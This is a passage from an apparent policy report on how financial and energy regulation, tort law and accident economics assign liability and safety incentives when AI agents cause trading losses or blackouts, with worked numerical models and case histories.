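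EU authorities have said less specifically about agents. The European Securities and Markets Authority stated in 2024 that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority found no significant contradiction between the AI Act and EU banking law, but it focused on credit scoring. Singapore's central bank addressed agents more directly that month, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial firms. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would list their uses of AI and apply stronger controls to the riskier ones.

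### The bank's 20 minutes

Under the EU rules, the bank in the trading case would have difficulty defending its controls. Its agent misread a limit, but that error should not have mattered if separate software had enforced the same limit. If the software existed but its limit was too high, the bank would have to explain how it chose that limit. If alerts arrived within seconds, the authority would ask why nobody used the kill function for 20 minutes. Each of these failures could breach Article 17 even if the agent had made a profit.

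MiFID II requires national laws to allow maximum fines on companies of at least €5 million or up to 10% of annual turnover. The authority could also restrict the bank's trading. In the UK, it could investigate the head of trading, who would need to show what tests and limits the bank had before the accident. In the United States, a broker with these weaknesses would risk a case like the one against Knight.

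The bank's duty to report the event under DORA is less certain. DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of the firm's systems, and the bank could argue, like the distributor under NIS2, that its computers worked normally. An authority might answer that a system that sends unintended orders is not secure. The bank would be wise to report the event, since its regulator would almost certainly learn of €90 million in unintended trades anyway.

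Other investors would probably receive no compensation. Most of the bank's €90 million went to the traders on the other side of its orders, so investors as a group gained, but anyone who bought while the agent was pushing prices up paid too much. In the Knight case, the SEC found that the firm's orders made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. It acknowledged that some investors got better prices and others got worse ones, but the sanctions NYU lists include no compensation for those who got worse prices.

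Exchanges can give limited help by cancelling trades made at clearly wrong prices. They do this sparingly, partly because it takes away the gains of investors who traded in good faith. After Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

An investor who sued would face further obstacles. The American market access rule does not expressly let investors claim damages, and a claim for securities fraud requires intent or recklessness. MiFID II requires member states to have some mechanism for compensation but leaves the conditions to national law, where the usual limits on claims for pure economic loss may apply. British law lets private individuals sue over breaches of many FCA rules, but generally does not let companies do so if they were investing as part of their business. Even if an individual had a valid claim, hiring an expert to work out the undistorted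 price would cost more than the loss on a small trade.

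## How energy regulation holds the grid company responsible

Energy regulators, like financial ones, hold the regulated company responsible whatever software it uses. But they have few rules for automated decisions comparable to financial regulators' rules on algorithmic trading. Most of their operating rules assume that trained people run the control room, and the most detailed ones cover the high-voltage network, not the local wires in the blackout case.

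### The North American reliability standards

In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by providing for mandatory reliability standards to replace the voluntary ones. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity system, approves them for the United States.

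FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to write one, but it cannot write one itself. In July 2026, it ordered NERC to write standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). By October, a draft covering sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more had reached NERC's board (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). These rules treat AI companies as buyers of electricity and do not regulate software that runs the grid. However, the timeline suggests that FERC could get a proposed standard for AI agents within months if it asked for one.

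NERC keeps a register of the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage network. Each standard binds the companies registered for a particular role, such as transmission operator. An agent's developer and integrator would not normally be on the register, so NERC would pursue the grid company that used their product. The standards generally cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, and Congress excluded local distribution from them. State regulators therefore oversee most of the switches that the agent in the blackout case would control.

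### What the standards let an agent do

The operating standards were written for people and for fixed automation, so companies have to work out what they mean for an agent.

Transmission operators must staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which requires an exam and continuing training. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an AI agent cannot fill the position. But the rule does not require a person to carry out every step, so a company could arguably keep a certified operator on shift while an agent did most of the switching. If the operator could no longer follow what the agent was doing, the company would have trouble showing that a competent person was running the network.

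NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of the network. An agent can draft one, but a person has to issue it. When one person gives such an instruction to another aloud, the recipient must repeat it back, which catches misheard switch numbers. An agent that sends a signal directly to the company's equipment skips that check, so the company would need to build another check into the software.

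High-voltage networks already use automatic schemes that, for example, shut down a power plant when a certain line fails. NERC's definition of these schemes refers to predetermined conditions, and a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, reviews each scheme before it goes into service. An AI agent that plans its own steps does not fit this definition well. A company could more easily argue that its agent fits if the agent chose only among a few actions that engineers had already studied.

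Another standard requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data, show that quality to control room staff, and act on problems. A company that connected an agent to the data without the quality warnings would give it less information than the staff have.

FERC lists supply chain risk, monitoring inside networks and incident response among the subjects it has added to its mandatory cybersecurity standards since the first ones in 2008. One of the standards requires companies to record the software on their important systems and control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can update a model and change how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in that record. A utility might then follow its approval process and not notice that it has, in effect, a different agent.

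NERC and FERC have so far said more about AI's uses than about limits on its authority. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC's response to a request from the US Energy Department, focuses on how AI could support the reliability of the high-voltage network. It does not settle whether an AI agent may switch a line without approval.

### Penalties by the day

US law originally allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have raised the limit above $1.5 million. A violation that lasted 30 days could in theory lead to a penalty of more than $45 million, though actual penalties are usually much lower.

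One of the largest penalties followed a blackout in Florida. In February 2008, an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled two layers of protection while examining a faulty switch. A short circuit then spread into an outage that affected close to a million customers. In 2009, the company agreed to pay $25 million, including $5 million for reliability improvements. The company paid for one employee's action in the field, and there is no obvious reason it would have paid less if an AI agent had disabled the protection.

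### The European counterpart

EU Regulation 2017/1485, the guideline on running electricity transmission systems, makes each transmission company responsible for keeping its own network secure. Staff who operate the network in real time must complete training and obtain a certificate before they may work unsupervised. As in North America, the certificate is issued to an individual, and the regulation does not specify how much of the work a certified operator may leave to software.

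The guideline also requires the network to stay within safe limits after losing any single important element, such as a line or a power plant. This requirement, which engineers call the N-1 rule, would be a useful limit on an agent because separate software can simulate each proposed switching step and reject any that would break the rule. But the simulation relies on a model of the network, and if that model is out of date, the software can approve the agent's mistake.

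Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, the electricity cybersecurity code, covers companies whose digital failure could disturb electricity flows between countries. Authorities classify these companies as "high-impact" or "critical-impact", and both groups must assess their risks and adopt common security controls, including controls on suppliers. They must also report certain cyberattacks within four hours of realising that an attack is reportable. This duty would not apply to the blackout, because an agent misreading an old map is not a cyberattack. The code may not cover a small local distributor.

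National regulators enforce most European electricity law. Under the EU's 2019 electricity directive, they must be able to impose, or ask a court to impose, fines of up to 10% of annual turnover on transmission companies and on integrated groups that combine networks with generation or supply. If the distributor in the blackout case belonged to such a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit would be €200 million, five times the €40 million it could face under NIS2. However, the regulator would have to show a breach of electricity law, not just poor cybersecurity.

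### Why customers seldom recover for an outage

In the United States, customers' claims for compensation after an outage often fail because of the utility's tariff, the document that sets out its prices and terms. Once the state regulator approves the tariff, it binds customers whether or not they have read it. Many tariffs exclude liability for interruptions caused by ordinary negligence, so a customer has to prove gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

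The usual justification for limiting a utility's liability is that it must serve everyone at a regulated price, and full liability for every outage would raise everyone's bills. For example, the price a factory pays for power does not include insurance against the millions it would lose in an outage. This argument is reasonable for large customers, who can buy generators or insurance, but weaker for households, which cannot choose another network or negotiate the terms.

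The New York blackout of July 1977 shows how far the protection extends. Lightning struck transmission lines north of the city. The state power pool's dispatcher urged Consolidated Edison's system operator to disconnect customers, but he did not disconnect enough of them in time to save the rest of the network. Most of the city lost power, in some places for about a day, and looting broke out.

In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), a grocery chain sued over food spoiled and business lost in a blackout, and New York's highest court upheld the jury's finding of gross negligence (a lack of even slight care). In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison* (1984), the same court held that the utility could not dispute that finding again when the city and other public bodies sued. They could seek compensation for damage to their property, including damage by looters, but not for lost revenue or the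 extra wages they had paid during the blackout.

In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant who fell on dark stairs during a blackout lost his claim against the utility because he was not its customer for the electricity there, even though its gross negligence had already been established. A blackout victim in New York may therefore have to overcome both the tariff's limits on liability and the limits on whom the utility owes a duty.

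An agent might make a mistake fairly similar to an operator's failure to cut load in 1977. A court would look at the people behind the agent, though, and slight care is easier to prove than its absence. A distributor that had tested its agent, even inadequately, would probably be only negligent. One that kept the agent running after staff had repeatedly reported wrong switching would be more likely to lose its protection.

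Legislators have instead created some fixed payments for long outages, but a nine-hour blackout would not qualify under the rules in New York or Great Britain. When a widespread outage lasts more than 72 hours, New York utilities owe residential customers $25 a day and some compensation for spoiled food and medicine, and they cannot recover this money through their rates. In Great Britain, distributors generally owe a fixed payment if they fail to restore power within 12 hours, or within 24 hours if one incident affects at least 5,000 customers.

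### Great Britain, August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Within moments, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas plant lost much of their output, and small generators elsewhere disconnected. The grid lost almost 1,900 megawatts in total, but the system operator was holding enough reserve for only about 1,000. The grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to stop the fall. Distributors restored power to these customers within about 45 minutes, but some trains shut themselves down and needed a technician to restart them.

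Software, though not AI, played a part in the blackout. The control system at the Hornsea One wind farm reacted unstably to the disturbance on the network. The wind farm's owner had already planned a software update to make it more stable, and installed it the day after the blackout.

In January 2020, the energy regulator Ofgem announced that the companies behind the two generators would each pay £4.5 million. The distributor UK Power Networks paid £1.5 million because it began reconnecting customers before the system operator told it to. Ofgem did not find that this had made the blackout worse, but early reconnection could have endangered the recovery. An agent whose goal is to restore power quickly could easily make the same mistake.

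The companies voluntarily paid £10.5 million, or less than £10 for each customer who lost power. The money went to a fund for energy-related good causes, not to those customers. The companies paid because their equipment or conduct had not met the industry's technical rules. Under those rules, generators are supposed to withstand disturbances such as lightning, so the lightning did not excuse them.

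### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage up further. A Spanish government report in June 2025 found that the system had lacked enough capacity to control voltage. It criticised the system operator, Red Eléctrica, for its planning, and also criticised power plants that had not controlled voltage as the rules required or had disconnected improperly. Red Eléctrica rejected the criticism of its planning and blamed the power plants.

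ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, published its expert panel's final report on 20 March 2026. A representative of Spain's energy regulator, the National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC), told Spain's lower house of parliament that the panel had examined the technical causes and made recommendations, but had not assigned responsibility or interpreted the law. That left the CNMC to determine whether anyone had breached the rules.

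The CNMC opened its first penalty proceedings on 17 April 2026, almost a year after the blackout. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that they concerned Red Eléctrica and installations of Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola, Repsol and the Basque Energy Agency. The regulator opened more proceedings a week later (CNMC press release, 2026). Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* reports 11 new cases against Endesa alone, each about a different installation, and others against companies including TotalEnergies and Engie Cartagena.

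Only three of the first 56 proceedings were for alleged "very serious" breaches, one against Red Eléctrica and two against nuclear plant operators (Diari Catalunya, *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*). The total later reached about a hundred, with possible fines of up to €60 million (Renovables Verdes, *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout*). Proceedings can last up to 18 months (Renovables Verdes, *Iberdrola, under pressure due to the very serious sanctioning proceedings*), so the first ones could continue until October 2027.

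A company under investigation did not necessarily cause the blackout. The CNMC has repeatedly said that the blackout had many causes, and the nuclear industry's association says that the cases against its members are unrelated to it. MLex's *Spain’s energy regulator opens new probes into power firms over 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that the CNMC found signs of prolonged breaches and extended its investigations beyond the day of the blackout. A regulator can thus punish a plant for months of poor voltage control without proof that the plant caused the blackout, which a claimant in a lawsuit would need.

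What Red Eléctrica, the system operator, knew before the blackout may become important. At an inquiry in the Congreso de los Diputados, one speaker said that Iberdrola and other companies had warned Red Eléctrica of oscillations and abnormal voltages in the preceding days and on the morning of the blackout. If an AI agent had been managing the voltage, investigators would also need to know whether it had received those warnings.

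### New York's audit and Montana's law

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. The order covers gas, water and electricity companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each system is generative or an older kind of machine learning. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) reports that the first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November, and that the commission's staff consider AI in critical infrastructure a new kind of threat.

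The audit is an inventory and does not require anyone to approve an agent before use. Still, it makes an agent that arrived in a software update harder to overlook. A utility that tells the commission its agent only gives advice will also struggle to explain why the agent opened a switch. As with the OCC's framework for banks, a system's permissions matter more than the type of model.

A utility that knowingly ignores the order could face a penalty of up to $100,000 per offence under existing New York law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, according to a bill before the New York State Legislature. Hiding an agent for 30 days could therefore cost up to $3 million. The bill would let the commission set the penalty after considering the damage and other factors.

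Montana has a more direct rule. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to use computing, but it also requires a company that deploys an AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognised standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

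Montana's rule covers action as well as advice, but the company writes the policy itself and can do so after the system is in use. A switching agent may be most dangerous in its first weeks, when nobody has seen how it behaves on the company's network. The policy could matter more in court than to a regulator, since a claimant could point to any precaution the company promised but did not take.

### Customers or shareholders

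Regulators set or limit what a network monopoly can charge, so they influence who pays for its safety measures and its mistakes. In the traditional American method, the regulator adds up the company's reasonable operating costs, the yearly depreciation of its equipment, taxes, and a return on the money invested. It then sets prices that should bring in that total.

Suppose the distributor spends €10 million on separate software that checks every command from its agent. The regulator lets it recover the cost over ten years and earn 7% on the part not yet recovered. In the first year, customers pay €1 million for depreciation and €700,000 for the return, before tax. If the distributor has 5 million customers, that is 34 cents each.

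Shareholders would have little reason to oppose such spending, because they earn a return on it. They may be less keen on extra control-room staff, whose wages usually earn no return even when customers pay them. This could push companies towards buying an agent and away from hiring the people to supervise it. Fixing prices for several years could also discourage testing, because a distributor that cuts its testing budget in that period may keep the saving, while one that unexpectedly needs more tests may have to pay for them. British regulation reduces this effect by splitting overspending and savings roughly equally between distributors and customers.

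Regulators can examine large safety programmes before utilities spend the money. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Regarding Electric Utility Climate* (2024), on plans to protect a network from extreme weather, has separate parts on costs and benefits, the effect on bills, and performance benchmarks. A commission could review an AI agent the same way, and refuse to let the utility charge customers for it until the utility had tested it with bad data.

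After an accident, the main question is usually whether the company acted prudently given what it knew at the time. In the blackout case, the costs would likely be treated as follows.

| Cost | Who usually pays |
|---|---|
| Approved software to check the agent's commands | Customers, over several years |
| Replacing the transformers (€2 million) | Customers if the distributor was prudent, otherwise shareholders |
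| Damages to the patient's family | Customers may fund insurance premiums and a normal level of claims; shareholders pay if the regulator finds imprudence |
| A fine | Shareholders |

When a grid company has no shareholders, its customers may end up paying its fines. FERC has said that non-profit grid operators such as the California ISO can ask to recover penalties through their charges. Customers also end up paying the fines of city-owned utilities and cooperatives, so a regulator that wants to influence managers there may do better with orders, public criticism or conditions on how the AI agent is used.

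A regulator that sets prices can also have mixed motives. The president of the CNMC, Spain's regulator, acknowledged that its blackout investigation coincided with its review of what Spanish networks may earn from 2026 to 2031, according to Ara's *The CNMC warns that it may impose multimillion dollar fines*. The companies' case for higher revenue would be stronger if the investigation found that the networks needed more investment, and weaker if it found mismanagement.

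### The blackout under energy rules

If the blackout happened in New York, NERC's standards would probably not apply, because the agent switched local lines. The state commission could investigate the distributor, check whether its AI report had mentioned the agent, and bar it from charging customers for the damaged transformers. Under a typical tariff, customers would have to prove gross negligence to recover damages, and the out-of-date map alone would probably not be enough. A factory that did prove gross negligence could cite *Food Pageant*, where the claim included lost business. The patient's family would face a further obstacle if the electricity account belonged to a landlord.

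In Great Britain, the distributor would lose some revenue, because Ofgem adjusts what distributors may earn according to how many customers lose power and for how long. In this case, 40,000 customers would lose a combined 21.6 million minutes of supply. The adjustment mostly does not depend on fault, so Ofgem would not need to know why the agent opened the switch. If the distributor had breached its licence, Ofgem could also investigate separately and fine it up to 10% of its turnover.

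In an EU country, the national regulator could ask whether the distributor had met its duty to run a secure and reliable network, and could order changes even if it imposed no fine. Spain's experience suggests that a decision could take years. Meanwhile, the distributor would have to decide whether to switch the agent back on, and energy law generally would not require it to wait for the regulator's decision.

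## What economic theory predicts about liability and safety spending

The prospect of paying for a second blackout may affect the distributor's decision to switch its agent back on, even if no rule requires it to wait. Economists have studied such effects since the 1970s with a simple model of accidents. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) surveys the model's main predictions.

### The accident model

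Suppose an accident involving an infrastructure agent would cause €100 million of harm. A company spends x million euros a year on safety, and the probability of an accident that year is 0.1/(1 + x). The figures here and in the examples below are invented. With no safety spending, the probability is 10%. The first million halves it to 5%, and each further million reduces it by less.

The expected harm is the probability multiplied by €100 million, or 10/(1 + x) million euros. The best level of spending for society minimises the sum of safety spending and expected harm:

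x + 10/(1 + x)

This sum is lowest when one more euro of safety spending prevents exactly one euro of expected harm. That happens when (1 + x)² = 10, so x is about 2.16.

| Safety spending | Probability of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | €10 million | €10 million |
| €1 million | 5% | €5 million | €6 million |
| €2.16 million | 3.2% | €3.16 million | €5.32 million |
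| €4 million | 2% | €2 million | €6 million |
| €9 million | 1% | €1 million | €10 million |

Even at the best level of spending, accidents sometimes happen. Reducing their probability from 3.2% to 1% would cost another €6.84 million and prevent only €2.16 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the company pays the €100 million whenever an accident happens. Its expected costs are then the same as society's, so it spends €2.16 million on safety.

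Under negligence, the company pays damages only if it spent less on safety than the court's standard of care. Suppose the court sets that standard at €2.16 million. A company that meets it has no other costs, while one that spends less has a total expected cost, including damages, of at least €5.32 million. The company therefore does best by meeting the standard, so negligence produces the same spending as strict liability.

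Under strict liability, a court only needs to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to determine how much care the company took and how much would have been best. If the court sets that standard too high, negligence can make the company overspend. For example, the company will comply with a mistaken standard of €4 million, because €4 million is less than €5.32 million.

### The Hand formula

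Courts seldom have a curve relating safety spending to risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a simpler test. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way.

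To match the accident model, P has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of an accident. Suppose a check on the map's date costs €50,000 a year and reduces the probability of the €100 million accident from 3.2% to 3.0%. The check prevents €200,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. If a second night supervisor costs €500,000 and reduces the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, the benefit is €100,000, so the company isn't negligent if it doesn't hire one. The formula is harder to apply when the loss includes a death, which has no market price.

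### How many agents to run

Strict liability and negligence lead to different results when a company chooses how much of a risky activity to carry out as well as how careful to be. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of careful drivers, who drive too much under negligence because they don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care. Careful taxi companies likewise don't include the harm to pedestrians in their fares, so they charge too little and carry too many passengers.

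An electricity distributor could make the same mistake with agents. Suppose it can install one agent in each of five districts. The first would save it €9 million a year, and the others €7 million, €5 million, €3 million and €1 million. Each agent needs €2.16 million of safety spending, and even then €3.16 million of expected harm remains.

Under strict liability, each agent costs the distributor €5.32 million, so it installs two. Under negligence, each agent costs it only the €2.16 million it spends on safety, so it installs four. The net benefit to society falls from about €5.4 million to €2.7 million, even though the distributor has been careful in every district. A court could in principle rule that four agents were too many, but it would need to know what each one was worth to the company.

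Strict liability has a similar weakness on the victims' side. A factory fully compensated for every outage would have less reason to move its most sensitive production elsewhere. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on each side's care can make both sides choose the right level of activity.

### When both developer and operator can reduce the risk

Earlier scholars of accidents often looked for the "least-cost avoider", the party that could prevent an accident most cheaply. Shavell points out that this idea assumes one party's precaution is enough. The idea works well for the date check. If the integrator can add one to its product for €50,000, while 20 distributors would each have to spend €30,000, the integrator should do it. But only the distributor can send someone to see whether the map matches the wires.

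When both the developer's and the operator's precautions affect the chance of an accident, the accident model needs a second variable. In this example, the developer spends x million euros on precautions, the operator spends y million, and the probability of an accident is 0.1/((1 + x)(1 + y)). Total cost is lowest when each spends about €1.15 million. The table compares this with two other results, assuming the companies have no agreement about each other's spending.

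| Rule | Developer spends | Operator spends | Probability | Total cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator pays for all harm | Nothing | €2.16 million | 3.2% | €5.32 million |
| Each pays for half the harm | €0.71 million | €0.71 million | 3.4% | €4.84 million |
| A court sets the right standard for each | €1.15 million | €1.15 million | 2.2% | €4.46 million |

When two companies split strict liability equally, each underspends on safety because it pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only half the benefit. Correctly set standards of care avoid this problem because if only one company fails to meet its standard, it has to pay for all the harm. This approach also requires the most knowledge from the court, which has to know what both companies should have done.

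A contract can achieve the same result if each company can check the other's spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing companies and finds that dividing existing liability between the developer and its customers changes only the price of the AI model. The developer charges more to cover the liability it takes on, and safety spending stays the same. This result differs from the one in the table because Tsoy's developer and its customers bargain over the customers' safety spending as well as the price.

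Tsoy also finds that the developer may spend too little on safety. Its safety training helps all its customers, but the developer negotiates with them one by one and cannot collect the full value. Together, the customers would sometimes be willing to pay for more. The model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes, so its findings have little bearing on a national blackout.

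Safety rules that apply to only one company can also make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that moves first and a specialist company that then adapts the developer's product. If a weak minimum standard binds only the specialist, the developer can cut its own safety spending, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The final product can then be less safe than with no rule. Suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the disagreement to simplifications in the earlier model, so the danger is plausible but not certain.

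Neither economic model shows which company should take a particular precaution. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers can best stop an AI model from reproducing sensitive data, but cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects it to particular tools. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the companies that adapt AI models are often smaller and less expert than developers, but work where the harm occurs. This description fits a small integrator better than a large grid company, which may know far more about its network than any developer does. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk, but its economic model does not produce a single liability rule.

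### Spending on what a court can see

In practice, courts see some precautions much better than others, although the analysis so far has assumed that they see everything a company does for safety. Approvals, documents and warnings leave obvious evidence, but an engineer's persistence in looking for strange failures leaves little. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. A court cannot include that in its standard of care, so the negligence rule gives the driver no reason to do it.

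The two-variable formula shows how large the distortion can be. Let x now be one company's spending on visible precautions and y its spending on hidden ones. The company should spend €1.15 million on each, or €2.31 million in total. Suppose the court sees only the visible precautions and sets its standard at €2.16 million, as if nothing else mattered. The company then spends that amount on approvals and documents and nothing on hidden precautions. Its total spending is close to ideal, but the probability of an accident is 3.2% instead of 2.2%.

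Real companies have other reasons to take hidden precautions. The bank in the trading case would lose €90 million of its own money, so it has good reason to test its agent thoroughly even if a court can't observe the testing. The distributor's own loss is only €2 million of the blackout's €8.3 million, so the distortion should be stronger for the distributor.

The usual remedy in theory is strict liability, which makes the company pay for harm however good its documents look. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where an AI vendor controls much of the evidence about its own product. In that model, liability tied directly to harm leads the vendor to reduce risk even if it can make its product look safe. Regulators can also judge results directly, for instance by giving an agent an out-of-date map and watching what it does.

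### Records and near misses

Investigating a near miss can make a company safer but also produce evidence against it. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats an AI system's logs and risk assessments as a modern form of the documents courts use to judge how careful a developer was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that organisations are unsure what liability they risk by recording and sharing incidents.

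Suppose an investigation would cost €100,000 and reduce the probability of a €100 million accident from 3% to 2.5%. The investigation is worthwhile because it prevents €500,000 of expected harm. But its report would list weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed. If an accident happened, that list would raise the chance of a negligence finding from 20% to 50%.

The company's expected damages would rise from €600,000 (3% × 20% × €100 million) to €1.25 million (2.5% × 50% × €100 million). Its lawyers would therefore have a financial reason to advise against the investigation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says companies already do this in cyber insurance, burying the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

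This distortion arises when a bad record costs a company more than a missing one. Under strict liability, the investigation would save the company €500,000 in expected damages, because the court would not consider whether the company had been careless. Mandatory logs would also reduce the distortion, as would Yao's proposal to let courts draw inferences from missing records.

Another remedy is a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. Under the version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a company can receive a lower penalty or none if it finds a violation through systematic audits, promptly discloses it and corrects it. There are exceptions for some serious cases and for bad faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better when combined with a safe harbour.

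European aviation combines a duty to report with protection for people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says EU aviation rules require the removal of identifying details and generally avoid punishing those who report, and it suggests a similar approach for AI incidents. This protection can make it harder for victims to prove their claims. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the investigators' report but let victims obtain the original logs.

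Companies investigate too little partly because they fear lawsuits and partly because they pay the whole cost of checking an AI system but receive only a small part of the benefit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that others benefit from the tools and knowledge that checking produces. Shared testing or a subsidy could correct this problem, but strict liability does not, because a company still pays nothing for accidents at other companies that its findings could have prevented.

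### Approval that checks nothing

Companies have a reason to pay for nominal human approval when an authority can verify that someone approved a plan but not that the person could have found a mistake in it. If a supervisor has to approve 500 switching plans in an eight-hour night, each one gets less than a minute. The company can still show that a person approved every plan, and the supervisor may be blamed if one is wrong.

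Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the AI Act's rules on human oversight have this weakness, because an authority mostly sees procedure, such as who received training. People also get worse at overriding a system that works well, because they get little practice at correcting it. In a study Bauer cites, 40 clinicians read knee scans, and excessive trust in the machine accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

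Another difficulty, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that agents ask their own users for approval, so the person who wants the task done also has to oversee it.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, thinks a provider can prove it has maintained real human oversight only by promising to pay if its work fails. The sum may have to exceed the customer's actual loss because failures are sometimes hard to prove. Courts do not always enforce such promises, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to do so.

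A simpler remedy would be to test the supervisors. The distributor could insert 20 faulty plans over a month and count how many the supervisors reject. If they catch only two, an authority should give their approvals little weight.

### Refusing useful automation

Under a negligence rule, a company may run too many agents. It may run too few if the law makes it pay for agents' mistakes but not for harm from its old methods.

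Suppose slow manual switching causes €6 million of expected harm a year, but the distributor pays only €1 million of it because slowness is rarely negligent. An agent would reduce the harm to €3 million, but under strict liability the distributor would have to pay all of it. Total harm would fall by €3 million a year, while the distributor's liability would rise by €2 million. The distributor would therefore keep the manual process unless the agent saved it enough money in other ways.

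The most direct remedy is to apply the same rule to both methods. Courts could also find companies negligent for failing to use a clearly safer agent, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests for professionals.

Unpredictable courts can have a similar effect. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that judicial errors discourage useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can encourage it if companies that comply face less liability. Hyperdimensional's sceptical essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* blames the growth of American liability for making companies wary of anything new. But such a safe harbour can bring back the visibility problem, because a company that can earn protection with documents and approvals will spend its money on those.

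### Small claims and rare disasters

A company may also concentrate on the accidents that cost it the most and neglect those that do the most harm. Suppose the distributor can spend €1 million on one of two safety programmes. One would prevent 20 claims a year of €60,000 each, saving €1.2 million a year. The other would reduce the yearly probability of a €500 million blackout from 1% to 0.5%, preventing €2.5 million of expected harm a year.

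If the distributor would pay only €100 million for the blackout, because the law excludes many claims or the company runs out of money, the second programme saves it €500,000, so it will choose the first. A manager who expects to change jobs within a few years has even less reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that may happen once in a century.

This distortion is weaker when the same precaution prevents both kinds of accident. An out-of-date map may cause several minor switching errors before it causes a blackout, so claims over the minor errors can give the distributor a reason to fix the map. Where disasters have separate causes, the proposed remedies are fines that reflect the losses nobody can claim, or direct rules such as the N-1 rule for electricity grids.

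### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Companies mostly know more than a regulator about the risks they control, which is a reason to rely on liability. The distributor knows its own network, and the integrator knows how it tested the agent. A regulator would have to learn both, and its rules might soon be out of date. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators cannot gather such detailed knowledge and that early rules can lock in early designs. The argument is weaker for basic precautions. A regulator can require separate software that blocks orders above a limit without understanding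 the model, and it can learn from incidents at many companies.

A small integrator could not compensate the victims of a large blackout, which favours regulation over liability. The likelihood that victims will not sue also favours regulation. In the blackout case, most households lost too little to sue over, and the factories mostly have no claim. The investors in the trading case have similar problems.

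In an example from Shavell, a victim certain to suffer $100 of harm will not sue because suing costs $200. If the injurer expected a lawsuit, however, he would take a $1 precaution that reduces the probability of harm to 1%, and the total expected cost, including legal costs, would fall from $100 to $4.

Suppose the company in the accident model expects to pay only a quarter of the €100 million, even under strict liability. It then minimises x + 2.5/(1 + x) and spends €0.58 million instead of €2.16 million, which doubles the probability of an accident to 6.3%.

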